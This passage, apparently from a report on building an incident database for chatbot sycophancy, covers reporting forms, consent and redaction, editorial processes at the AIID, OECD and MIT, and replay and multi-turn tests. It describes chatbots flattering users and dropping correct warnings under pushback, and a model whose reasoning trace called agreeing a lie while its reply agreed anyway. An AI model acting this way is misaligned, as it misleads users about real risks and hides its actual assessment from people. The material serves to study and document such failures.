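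The **pushback** field has to cover any warnings the chatbot gave the user and any challenges the user made to the chatbot. If the chatbot dropped a warning as soon as the user objected, an editor needs the whole sequence. Otherwise the company can quote the warning and the user can quote the praise, both accurately, without showing that the chatbot backed down.

**What the user then did.** The harm from sycophancy often depends on what the user does after reading the reply. The Agent Incident Registry has a category for events in which a person acted on a system's output, and 31 of its 36 records involved real harm. A form for reporting sycophancy should ask what the user did next and accept "nothing yet" as an answer. A report with that answer may still describe a near miss or support a linked record of a flaw in the model.

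The OECD and CSET lists and the template by Sidhu and colleagues have no separate fields for the last four of these. Reporters could put them in the general description, but many won't think to, and an editor can't compare pushback across 500 reports if only 40 people mentioned it. The general description is still worth keeping, because people will describe things that no designer anticipated. Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, also want investigators to gather both structured and unstructured data.

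### Required, optional and added later

A company can answer questions that a user can't, so the same field may be required from one and optional for the other.

| Field | From a user or relative | From a company or researcher | Editor's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and date of reply | Required; an estimate is enough | Required | Check against the transcript |
| User's belief or wish | Required | Required | Summarise without names |
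| Reply | Required; a summary is enough | Required, word for word | Choose an excerpt |
| What the user then did | Required; "nothing yet" is an answer | Required if known | Separate documents from recollection |
| How the reporter knows | Required | Required | Note whether an AI helped write the report |
| Exact model version | Optional | Required | Estimate from the date and release notes |
| Instructions or persona | Optional | Required | Mark hidden instructions as unknown |
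| Memory, turns and days, pushback | Optional | Required | Complete from the transcript |
| Transcript | Optional | Required for tests | Redact |
| Harm type, severity, link to the system | Not asked | Optional | Add |
| Sycophancy label, linked flaw record | Not asked | Optional | Add |

A user has to answer only the first five rows, and can answer "don't know" to any of them. Dixon and Frase argue that simple, practical categories are more likely to bring in reports than sophisticated ones, which seems especially true when people are reporting something embarrassing in their spare time. An editor can ask for the rest later. Sidhu and colleagues would number each first report so that follow-ups can be linked to it, and would leave detailed technical information and causal analysis to the follow-ups. CSET also recommends an independent agency to uncover facts that aren't apparent at the time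 of the report.

This arrangement departs from the general templates in two ways. The OECD requires reporters to choose a severity level, but an angry user and an ashamed one might rate the same loss differently. An editor who has read many reports can be more consistent. Sidhu and colleagues require the reporter's first name and surname. A sycophancy database needs a way to contact reporters, at least for a while, but an employee or an embarrassed user may be more willing to give an email address than a full name.

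### Collecting transcripts

A transcript is usually the best evidence a user can supply. It can show whether the user or the chatbot first suggested an idea, how the chatbot responded to doubts, and whether it gave a warning that the user has forgotten. An editor can also check the user's account against the transcript, which makes it less of a problem if a chatbot helped write the account, as ChatGPT may have done with the Washington state complaint.

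A pasted transcript isn't proof, however, because a user can edit it or leave out the message in which they asked for only praise. Ezell and colleagues note that users who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find its own logs. A database's operators could request the same ID and, if the user agreed, ask the company to confirm that the transcript was complete.

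The company may no longer have the logs, though. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Many people notice harm from sycophancy well after 30 days have passed, so a reporting form should tell them to save a copy of the conversation before they do anything else.

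#### Consent

The consent form should ask about each use of a conversation separately. A user may let an editor read a conversation about their marriage but not want the company to see it again, or may let researchers study it as long as nobody publishes any of it. The form should also say how long the database will keep the conversation and explain that withdrawing permission won't remove copies others have already downloaded. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies monitoring their systems collect only the data they need, for a stated purpose, and a database that criticises those companies should meet the same standard.

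Some people can't give meaningful consent when they first report. Someone in the middle of a delusion may believe that the world needs to read every message. The editor could store the transcript unread, or read only enough to deal with an immediate danger, and ask again for consent a few weeks later. If a parent reports a teenager's conversation, as the mother in Utah could have done, the editor should normally ask the teenager too.

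#### Other people in the conversation

Users can consent only for themselves, but conversations about personal problems often include details about other people. A man asking whether to leave his wife may describe her depression, his brother's debts and a colleague's affair. None of these people agreed to be in a database, and he may be especially unwilling to ask his wife. Before anyone outside the editorial team sees the transcript, an editor should identify these people only by roles such as "partner" or "colleague" and cut whatever doesn't affect the chatbot's reply.

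#### The risk of re-identification

Removing names doesn't make a transcript anonymous, because the remaining details can still identify the user. A small town may have only one midwife who keeps bees and has sued her landlord. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even after an organisation has replaced names with codes or combined many people's data. Chat transcripts may be especially risky, because a user might have posted the same sentence under their own name on social media.

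An editor can remove identifying details, as NASA's analysts do, but should keep those that affect how serious the advice was. If "lithium" becomes "a medication", readers can no longer judge how dangerous it was to praise the user for stopping it. The editor should blur other details, such as the town, the employer and the exact date.

For most reports, the database should publish a summary and a few short excerpts that the user has approved. It could keep the full transcript under restricted access for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and then delete it. The drawback is that later researchers couldn't check the editor's work. But a leak of thousands of private conversations could easily do more harm than the flattery in them, and hardly anyone would submit conversations after that.

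### An invented report, from free text to record

Everything in this example is invented, including the chatbot, Pelican. A man submits the following account in September 2026:

> I lost my job in April and wanted to start a food truck. I talked it through with Pelican for weeks and it was very positive about the idea. I think it said once that I should check about pitches, but I told it I knew the area and it said to trust my instincts, so I spent £22,000 of my payoff on a van. Then my sister Karen, who works for the council, told me Marlby only has six pitches and none is free until 2028. I've just sold the van for £15,500. I had Pelican on the Coach setting. I don't know what version it was. I've still got the chats.

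The account includes the product, the man's wish, a summary of the reply, the persona and what he did next. It leaves out the date of the reply, the memory setting and the length of the conversation. The editor asks about the memory setting and invites him to upload the chats, with separate permissions for reading and publishing them.

The transcript changes the story in two ways. Pelican had twice raised the right problem by advising the man to check for pitches, but dropped the advice each time he objected, which makes its behaviour look worse. The man had also forgotten that, just before the second warning, he told Pelican he had made up his mind and only wanted some support. That request makes the praise easier to defend.

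Pelican's release notes show that version 3.4 replaced 3.3 on 2 June, during the conversation. The editor uses the date of the final reply to estimate which version produced it, then completes the record.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Pelican, consumer app | Reporter |
| Date of final reply | June 2026 | Transcript; exact date withheld |
| Model version | 3.4 for the final reply | Estimated from release notes |
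| Instructions or persona | Coach setting; hidden instructions unknown | Reporter |
| Memory | On | Reporter |
| Length | 64 turns over 37 days | Transcript |
| User's belief or wish | Wanted to put his payoff into a small food business; said he had decided and wanted support | Transcript |
| Reply | Praised the plan and told him to trust his instincts | Transcript; user approved an excerpt |
| Pushback | Pelican twice advised checking for a place to trade; the user objected, and it dropped the advice both times | Transcript |
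| What the user then did | Bought equipment, found nowhere to trade, sold it at a loss | Reporter; no documents seen |
| Harm | Financial, £5,000 to £10,000 | Editor, from the reporter's figures |
| Link to the system | Alleged contributing factor; overreliance | Editor |
| Sycophancy label | Awaiting review | Editor |

Under the OECD's seven mandatory criteria, the record would have shown that a man lost money after relying on a chatbot's advice. It would not have had to include that Pelican twice withdrew a correct warning, which is the behavior an engineer would most want to test. With this record, Pelican's developer could run a similar conversation on version 3.4, with the Coach setting on and off, and see whether Pelican keeps its warning when the user objects. The record doesn't show whether the man would have bought the van anyway, so the editor describes the link as "alleged".

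The editor has removed the town, the sister and her job, and replaced the £6,500 loss with a range. The first draft still mentioned a food truck, because the editor thought readers needed it to judge the advice. When the man read the draft, he asked for "small food business" instead, since everyone in Marlby knew whose van it was.

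## Turning incoming reports into reliable records

Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) usually have only a news article to work from, rather than a person who can answer their questions. They must decide whether the article describes a new incident, whom to name and how much to state as fact. The OECD leaves most of these decisions to software, which is faster but makes mistakes that an editor would probably catch.

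### How an article becomes an AIID record

Suppose a local newspaper writes about the woman who stopped taking her medication after a chatbot congratulated her, and a reader sends the article to the AIID. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to enter the article as a report before they work on any incident record. The editor keeps the journalist's wording and removes only clutter such as advertisements and menus. The submission form can fetch the text automatically, but the editor has to check it against the original page.

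The woman relied on the chatbot's answer and fell ill, so her case passes the test for inclusion. The editor then searches the existing records for the company, the place and any distinctive phrases. Where the article goes depends on what it describes and what the editor finds:

- If the database already has this woman's case, the article joins that record. A later lawsuit or official inquiry would join it too.
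- If the same chatbot encouraged a different woman in much the same way, with similar results, her case is a variant of the first.
- If the cases look alike but nobody has identified one of the chatbots, the editor normally opens a new record and links the two as "related", because a variant must involve the same system.
- If the article warns about chatbots and medication without describing a particular case, the editor files it as an issue.

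An editor who can't tell whether two articles describe the same event should save the report and ask for a review.

Next, the editor names the parties. If the newspaper mentions only "a chatbot", the editor can't assume it was ChatGPT just because ChatGPT is popular. Atherton and McGregor apply the same rule to a bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated errors. Editors name Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that filed it, but they don't use the firm's client list to guess who made the AI tool. The editor would list the woman as "chatbot users" unless she had chosen to speak publicly, for instance as a plaintiff. This protects her only partly, because the article attached to the record may print her name.

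The record also needs a date. Editors use the date of the harmful event or, if they can't find that, the date when harm first occurred. They take the date from a lawsuit or news article only if nothing better is available. The woman's record could reasonably use the day the chatbot congratulated her or the day she fell ill, so the editor should explain the choice in a note.

Finally, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters that readers who haven't seen the article can understand. A suitable title might be "Chatbot Allegedly Praised Woman's Plan to Stop Medication Before She Fell Seriously Ill". "Before" is better than "causing" because the newspaper may have established the order of events but not the cause.

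Turning reports into records is slow. In an interview on the AI Incident Database (AIID) site, one editor said it can be time-consuming to find the first date of harm and the system's developer. Classifying the harm takes even longer. According to the AIID's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two people independently classify each incident using CSET's categories, and others review their work. When the AIID had just over 750 incidents, only 214 had CSET classifications.

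### Events that don't fit neatly into one record

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth and colleagues describe cases that are hard to record under these rules. In one, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm came into use, and it is hard to say when the harm ended, since many of the families' children went into foster care. Editors could treat the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. The AIID has a single record for it, which keeps the scandal recognisable but hides how its effects differed between families.

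Public reports of investigations into car crashes pose a different problem, because they often don't give enough detail to tell one crash from another. For example, US regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, but an editor who knows only that total can't create a separate record for each crash.

Incident 348 is the case closest to sycophancy. YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but the AIID treated the alleged effect on society as an incident. Under the current guide, a study showing that a chatbot tells people what they already believe would probably be classified as an issue. A researcher who searched only incidents could therefore find the YouTube case and miss the study.

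### How the OECD monitor sorts the news

The OECD's monitor builds its entries in five steps, according to the OECD:

1. A news service groups articles about the same event, and the monitor takes the groups that mention AI.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards groups that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. Language models classify each article from its full text, and the group takes the most common label.
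4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and categories from three articles by highly ranked outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new group belongs with any of them.

The monitor does this every day for events that are one to four days old. The OECD puts the monitor's output at around 10 new incidents and hazards a day in one place and at an average of 30 in another. The AIID added fewer than two records a day in the summer of 2026.

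The vote among articles in the third step helps when one journalist has misunderstood a story, but much less when ten outlets have rewritten the same agency report, because all ten will repeat any mistake in it.

The monitor also stops adding articles to an entry after four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. This is a serious weakness for tracking sycophancy, because a death, the family's lawsuit and the verdict may be years apart, and the monitor could record them as three incidents.

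### How MIT re-labels existing records

The MIT AI Incident Tracker starts with incidents that AIID editors have already accepted, so it can't add a false incident. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the two requests the tracker makes to a language model for each incident. In the first, the model reads the reports, lists the harms and classifies the risk and its cause. In the second, it rates the severity of the harms from that list, without seeing the articles' commentary, which had contributed to mistakes. The tracker stores a short justification for each decision so that people can look for the source of an error.

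Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. Two reviewers classified ten incidents independently and then agreed on a final answer for each. The researchers compared eight models' classifications with those answers.

The researchers used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement on scaled ratings. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and large disagreements count much more heavily than small ones. The two reviewers' agreement with each other was only 0.31 on severity but 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU AI Act. Four of the eight models scored below zero on risk level when compared with the reviewers' final answers. After the researchers clarified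 their instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on all five sets of categories.

This result is encouraging but weak. The researchers tested the instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them, though they plan to use separate incidents in future. Matching the reviewers on severity is also a low standard when the reviewers agreed so little with each other. Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time when the researchers repeated a request, but it could be repeating the same mistakes.

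The strongest argument for using a model here is scale. The tracker covers far more incidents than CSET's annotators had classified, and researchers can rerun it whenever they change the categories.

### Matching new reports automatically

Matching a report to an existing incident may be easier to automate. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used an October 2024 copy of the AIID with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. It left out issues, which have no incident to match.

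Their program turns the title and text of each report into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for each incident. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The score is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions, so two articles about the same robot accident should score highly even if they use different words. The program ranks all the incidents by this score and shows the editor the best matches.

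Russo and colleagues trained the program on three-quarters of the reports and tested it on the other 475. The correct incident was among the top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, so it was missing for about nine reports. With titles alone, accuracy fell to 77.2%. A conventional keyword search using the full text was accurate 58.4% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how well the program would work for an editor. Every report in the data already belonged to an incident, so the researchers could not test whether the program recognises a new one. It would rank the existing incidents even if none of them matched. As the researchers added training data in date order, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 94.0%, dropped to 88.3%, and then recovered to 95.3%. An editor who relied on the program during the dip would have missed more than one match in ten, although the researchers describe the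 results as consistent improvement.

Reports of sycophancy may be harder than average to match by comparing their texts. Lawsuits about two teenagers who died after confiding in the same chatbot could use nearly identical language, while a news story about one of the deaths could have little in common with a later technical report on the model. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing texts may miss causes that the reports don't describe. Their program is best used as they intend, to give an editor a shortlist.

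### Comparing the three processes

| | AIID editors | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Varies; some records appear more than a year after the event | Usually within days of news coverage | Depends on the AIID |
| Coverage | Events that people submit or editors find | International news about AI | Incidents already in the AIID |
| Main cost | Editors' time | Running the models, and users' time spent spotting bad entries | Two model requests per incident, plus checks |
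| Likely errors | Inconsistent judgements, missed events | Unrelated stories joined, one event split into several | Wrong category or severity |

To be both fast and accurate, a database could use software to find articles and suggest matches, then have a person decide whether each article describes a specific event. Until then, the entry could be published with a clear "unreviewed" label. Even if the monitor produces 30 entries a day, one person could review them in two and a half hours, at five minutes each. That is little staff time for an intergovernmental organisation, and it would stop some obvious mistakes.

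### What went wrong in the OECD's sycophancy entry

The OECD's entry *AI Sycophancy and Rising Vulnerabilities Lead to Social and Cybersecurity Harms*, dated 10 March 2026, is one of those mistakes. It combines a Stanford study of sycophancy with a report about a 34.6% rise in AI-related software vulnerabilities. The monitor labelled it an incident on the grounds that both parts described harm that had already happened.

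The study is almost certainly the one by Cheng and colleagues, which measured how flattery affected people's willingness to apologise. The Associated Press (2026) reports that *Science* published it on 26 March, so the entry must have relied on an earlier version. Malik (2025) had written about the findings the previous October.

The other half comes from *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, which the security company Trend Micro published on 3 March under its TrendAI brand. They counted 2,130 AI-related vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, based on entries on the CVE list, which can include flaws that nobody has exploited. The monitor's summary nevertheless claims that the rise led to more data theft and fraud.

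An AIID editor's ordinary checks would have caught each error:

| Error | Check that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| One entry covers two unrelated subjects | Say what happened, to whom and in what setting; no single answer fits both |
| A study counts as an incident | Identify a specific event; a study of a general pattern is an issue |
| Vulnerabilities count as harm | Look for an attack that harmed or nearly harmed a real target |
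| The summary describes harm "globally" | Compare the summary with the source; all the participants in the study's experiments were in the US |
| Findings from October have a March date | Look for an earlier date before using that of a news article |

Better matching might not have prevented the first error. The monitor's published explanation refers to "the article", in the singular, so both subjects may have come from one news round-up. AIID editors also receive articles about several harms, but they can attach the same article to more than one record.

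The mistake also affects the entry's categories, which include economic harm alongside psychological harm, so someone searching for financial losses would find a study about apologies. An AIID editor would have filed the study and the vulnerability report as separate issues. The study's tests could support flaw records for the models it covered if the researchers supplied the conversations.

The OECD marks the summary and the explanation as AI-generated and warns that it doesn't verify the information in the monitor. The explanation is especially useful because readers can see why the software assigned the label and where its reasoning failed. But someone who downloads thousands of entries to count them is unlikely to read each one.

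### What the news leaves out

Careful editing can't recover events that no journalist covered. In an interview for *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton, who edits the AIID, calls the world's news reporting "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". He adds that people don't submit every published story to the database, so the AIID also misses some of the harms that journalists do report.

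Journalists also leave out facts that an editor needs. More than a third of the AIID's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. In Atherton's example, articles about scams on Facebook and Instagram mention Meta but not "what tools were used to create the scam". Articles about sycophancy usually name the chatbot, but if they don't give its version or quote its warnings, neither an editor nor a language model can fill in those fields.

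The AIID also misses some kinds of incidents more than others. Atherton and McGregor expect it to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. A lawsuit against OpenAI in California is therefore much more likely to enter the database than a family's complaint about a little-known chatbot in a country with a weak press.

The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. Court records could help document sycophancy because they sometimes contain long extracts from conversations, as in the Raine case. They would still cover mostly the worst outcomes, since few people sue over lesser harms such as wasted time.

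### Recording doubt and correcting mistakes

Because the AIID accepts allegations, its wording has to show how strong the evidence is. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for a claim in a pending lawsuit. They can state an event directly if the company has admitted it or a court has found that it happened. If the company settles without admitting wrongdoing, the claim remains an allegation.

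However, one "allegedly" in a title can't show which part of a report is in doubt. In the woman's case, a transcript might prove that the chatbot praised her plan, and a doctor might confirm that she fell ill. Whether she would have stopped her medication anyway is much less certain. A record should show the evidence for each of these claims separately.

The AIID already hosts a taxonomy that works roughly this way, called Goals, Methods, and Failures. Its annotators mark each classification as "known" or "potential" and save the supporting passage with their reasoning. Other editors can then upgrade or downgrade the classification, as Paeth and colleagues explain. This is more useful than a single confidence score for a record because readers can see which classifications better evidence would change.

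New evidence can also change the account itself. If the full transcript showed that the chatbot had twice told the woman to see her doctor, the editor should rewrite the description and add a dated note explaining why. If she turned out to have forged the transcript, there might be no evidence left against the chatbot. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to reclassify or remove a record when they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved.

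Deleting a record would leave anyone who had already cited it without an explanation. It would be better to keep the record's number, add a short statement that the editors had withdrawn the record, and remove the company's name so that a false accusation didn't stay attached to the company. The AIID does something similar with duplicates by redirecting the old number to the surviving record.

Corrections are harder in the OECD's monitor, which generates an entry's summary when the entry is added and doesn't normally attach articles published more than four days after the event. If a newspaper retracted the woman's story two weeks later, the retraction might appear as a new event or not at all, while the original entry continued to describe the harm from the chatbot as fact.

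## Judging whether a report shows sycophancy

An editor can check a date or a company's name against a source, but has to judge whether a chatbot's reply was sycophantic. Even researchers who measure sycophancy look for different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three published tests. A model counts as sycophantic on the first if it changes a factual answer when the user objects, on the second if it agrees with the user's opinion, and on the third if it goes too far to protect the user's self-image. A model that comforted someone before giving them correct but unwelcome advice could pass the first two tests and fail the third.

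A database therefore needs its own codebook, the written rules that coders follow when labeling reports. A workable one would have coders ask two questions about a reply, rule out four other explanations, and then grade the evidence.

### Did the reply favour the user's view?

The coder first asks what the user believed or wanted before the chatbot replied. The man with the food truck, for example, wanted to spend his payoff on a van. If a user had no apparent view or wish, the chatbot had nothing to agree with, and a bad answer must have some other cause.

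The coder then asks whether the reply endorsed that belief or wish against the evidence or the user's interests. The coder can look up a factual claim, but has to judge a plan by what a candid adviser would have said with the information the chatbot had at the time. The food truck's failure doesn't prove that the praise was undeserved. Pelican may not have had the information that Marlby had only six pitches, but it had enough to tell the man to check, and it did so before backing down.

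*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) offers more detailed rules for this judgement. In its example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and asks for help with a complaint. The model fails if it accepts the suspicion because it assumes a team lead must know best, or if it gives way when the lead insists without adding evidence. It also fails if it drafts a demand for dismissal over one missed deadline or buries its main objection among minor edits, even if every statement in the reply is true.

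Coders also judge severity by finding the strongest sentence in the user's favour and imagining the reply without it. The failure is mild if the recommendation would stay the same, and more serious if the user would come away with a different message. It is most serious if the favoured claim is the whole point of the reply or comes back later in the conversation. Without "trust your instincts", Pelican's warning about pitches would have stood. Because Pelican dropped the warning twice, the case belongs in the most serious group.

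### Four other explanations

A report may show a plain factual error rather than sycophancy. A model that has wrongly learned that lava is the only hazard in an eruption will give that answer to every user, whatever the user thinks. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, separate such errors from sycophancy by asking each question once before putting any pressure on the model. At that stage, four commercial models failed to give the correct position on 2 to 8 of 100 questions that contained a false assumption, and three small open models failed on 37 to 52. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) is stricter and counts only questions that the model still answers correctly after the researchers swap the answer options. An editor can look for an earlier correct answer in the transcript, such as Pelican's first warning.

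A model may also change its answer because the user is right. Pulipaka and colleagues reran SycEval, an older test that counts any change from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, as sycophancy. With a recent model as the grader, SycEval flagged 40 of 400 exchanges, but their own method classified 20 of those as not sycophantic. They read those 20 and found that the chatbot had corrected a mistake in nine and kept its answer in the other 11, which the grader had misread. A coder should therefore check whether the user offered a new fact or argument, or only repeated the objection.

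**Role play the user asked for** can explain flattery, as when someone asks a chatbot to play a fawning courtier. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tests 13 models both as ordinary assistants and in 275 assigned characters, which shows how much of the agreement comes from the character. But this explanation holds only while the user treats the conversation as fiction. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

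**Obedience to instructions.** A student who asks for the best arguments on one side of a debate should get a one-sided answer. But the coder has to read the request closely, because a user who asks for support hasn't asked for false reassurance. The record should list hidden instructions from the company as a possible cause, but a reply that follows them can still count as sycophantic, because the user never asked for them.

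**Ordinary warmth.** A chatbot can acknowledge that someone is upset without agreeing with them. The emotional validation measure in ELEPHANT, a benchmark whose development Cheng led, doesn't make this distinction. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested it on pairs of equally warm replies with opposite conclusions, it flagged both replies.

If a database made the same mistake, companies could improve their records by making their chatbots cold. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its rate of sycophantic failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. But in a separate set of conversations, it ignored or misrepresented what users had shared, or overrode their choices, 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth reduced the rate of sycophantic failures to 24.9% without making the model colder. The researchers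 had tuned that prompt to their own rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

### Grading the evidence

| Grade | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A complete transcript, no better explanation, and repeated tests showing that the same version responds to the user's stance | A short exchange about medication that testers can reproduce |
| Probable | A complete transcript and no better explanation, but no adequate repeat test | Pelican and the food truck |
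| Possible | A specific account or excerpt that fits, with at least one other explanation still open | The Utah mother's complaint to the FTC, which has no transcript |
| Unsupported | No identifiable sycophantic reply, or evidence that favours another explanation | The complaint that GPT-4o's successor had less empathy |

The Pelican case is a close call. The man told Pelican that he knew the area, but that didn't establish whether a pitch was free. He asked for support only after Pelican had dropped its first warning, so the request might explain its second retreat but not its first. He had also chosen the Coach setting, but a coach can encourage someone and still tell him to find a pitch before buying a van. The editor can replace "awaiting review" with "probable" and note that the setting's hidden instructions may have contributed.

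The grade describes the evidence about the reply, not how serious the harm was. A case that ended in a death might be graded only "possible" because the family has no transcript, while a harmless mistake about volcanoes could be "confirmed". The record should show severity separately, because readers may otherwise take "confirmed" to mean "serious".

### Replaying the prompt

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) points out that calling an answer sycophantic is a claim about what caused it. The claim is that the same model, given the same facts, would have answered differently if the user had taken another view. A transcript shows only how the model responded to the view the user took. The strongest test is to rerun the prompt with the user's view changed to each of the alternatives.

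Take the woman who told a chatbot that she wanted to stop her medication. A tester would proceed as follows:

1. Use the same model version, settings and standing instructions.
2. Write three versions of her message that contain the same facts. In one she wants to stop, in another she states no preference, and in the third she wants to continue.
3. Run each version 200 times in new conversations, because a model can answer the same message differently each time.
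4. Have coders count the replies that endorse stopping without a doctor's advice. The coders shouldn't know which version produced each reply.

Suppose the chatbot endorses stopping in 60 replies when she wants to stop, 16 when she has no preference and 4 when she wants to continue. Comparing these counts shows that the chatbot gives this dangerous advice far more often to someone who wants to hear it, whereas the first count alone would show only that it gives the advice. With ten runs of each version, the tester might have seen three endorsements in one version and none in another, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

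Bhalla and Gligorić turn such a comparison into a single score:

S = log₁₀[(*p*₁ + τ) / (*p*₂ + τ)]

Here *p*₁ is the rate at which the model gives an answer when the user favours it, and *p*₂ is the rate when the user opposes it. The tiny constant τ prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the user's stance made no difference. The woman's case gives log₁₀(0.30 / 0.02), or about 1.18, because the chatbot endorsed stopping 15 times as often when she wanted to stop. Across six models judging disputes from Reddit, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, or ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3.

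The score can mislead when one rate is zero. Mistral scored 5.97 on a set of prompts asking which of two answers was better. With 500 questions and a τ of one in a million, it could score that high only if it never chose the answer the user had spoken against. If it had chosen that answer once, the score would have been below 3. A database should publish both rates and the number of runs, because a reader can't recover them from the score.

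Testing both sides of a question also keeps testers from mistaking a model's own opinions for sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports 20 trials for each side of a question. On cats versus dogs, the model agreed with one side every time and with the other 95% of the time. On remote work, it agreed with one side every time and with the other only 10% of the time. Testing only the first side of each question would have shown perfect agreement on both, although the model agreed with users on either side about pets and favored one side on remote work.

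When a report is about praise for someone's work, it may be easier to vary the work's stated author than the user's stated opinion of it. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses a test of whether a model favours an idea more when it comes from the user than from someone else. A tester could submit the same short story as "mine" and as "my colleague's" and compare the reviews.

The tester must change only the stance between versions. *BASIL* (2025) warns that a reworded prompt can introduce valid evidence, and the model may then be right to change its answer. If the woman writes that her psychiatrist has agreed to a gradual withdrawal, all three versions must include that fact.

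### When a replay isn't enough

The man and Pelican exchanged 64 turns, and many of his messages would have responded to something Pelican had just written. If a tester reversed the man's opinion in the third message, the fourth might no longer make sense. The tester could keep the transcript and rerun only the final reply, but the transcript would already contain weeks of praise, and the test couldn't show what led Pelican to give it. A test with a shortened conversation could show that version 3.4 tends to drop its warnings. That would support a linked flaw record, but the man's own record should stay at "probable".

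Personal memory causes a similar problem for a tester with a new account. Even an exported conversation may leave out part of what the model received. Moore and colleagues omitted messages that ChatGPT marks as hidden from the user, and they note that these can influence the visible reply.

Reports about a retired model are even harder to check. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update after four days, so outsiders can't replay a prompt on it. They could test a later version of GPT-4o, but it may behave quite differently. Only a company that has kept the old version can replay the prompt on it.

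As a result, the worst cases, such as delusions that grow over months, will rarely be rated above "probable". This will frustrate families, but lowering the standard would make "confirmed" mean little more than that an editor found the transcript convincing. Companies could help by keeping old model versions and rerunning disputed conversations on them with the user's permission.

### Measuring sycophancy over many turns

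Researchers can study longer conversations by having a language model play the user. Tang and colleagues use a simulated user who is wrong, never gives in and makes a new argument each time, for up to 25 turns. Another model scores each reply from 4, when the model under test firmly holds the correct position, to 0, which Tang and colleagues call a collapse, when it asserts the user's false claim as its own.

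| Model | False assumptions: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

These collapse rates include the few questions that a model got wrong at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which could have biased the results in its favour, though a human reviewer agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

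In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but it gave in on the twelfth turn. In its reasoning trace, it described agreeing as a lie and planned a correction, which never appeared in the reply. When the models whose traces the researchers could read gave in, their traces still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the turns analysed. If the developer shared it, a trace like this would be excellent evidence that a reply was sycophantic rather than mistaken.

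Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with the model giving way. Its position weakened in 44.3% of the turns that used one. This is worrying because a distressed person may make such appeals without meaning to press the chatbot to agree.

Pulipaka and colleagues use gentler conversations of five user messages and five replies. Under an ordinary prompt, the failure rates of eight models in the sycophancy scenarios ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). In 94% of the failures, the judge cited a reply after the first one. An editor who sees only a screenshot of the opening exchange could therefore miss the sycophancy.

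Neither set of rates shows how often real conversations go wrong. Most people are less stubborn than Tang and colleagues' simulated user, and Pulipaka and colleagues favoured scenarios that one of their eight tested models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed.

Counting every change of stance as sycophancy would include changes that were justified. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) measures how many turns a model takes to change its stance and how often it switches. These measures make sense when the user adds nothing new. But when Pulipaka and colleagues applied them to 55 conversations in which the user gave valid new evidence, they recorded a change of stance in 25, at least 14 of which were justified. An editor who records the turn on which a chatbot changed its stance should also record what the user had just told it.

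### What 391,562 messages can show

Moore and colleagues collected real conversations from 19 people, because simulations can't show what chatbots wrote to people who came to harm. Some of the 19 responded to a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

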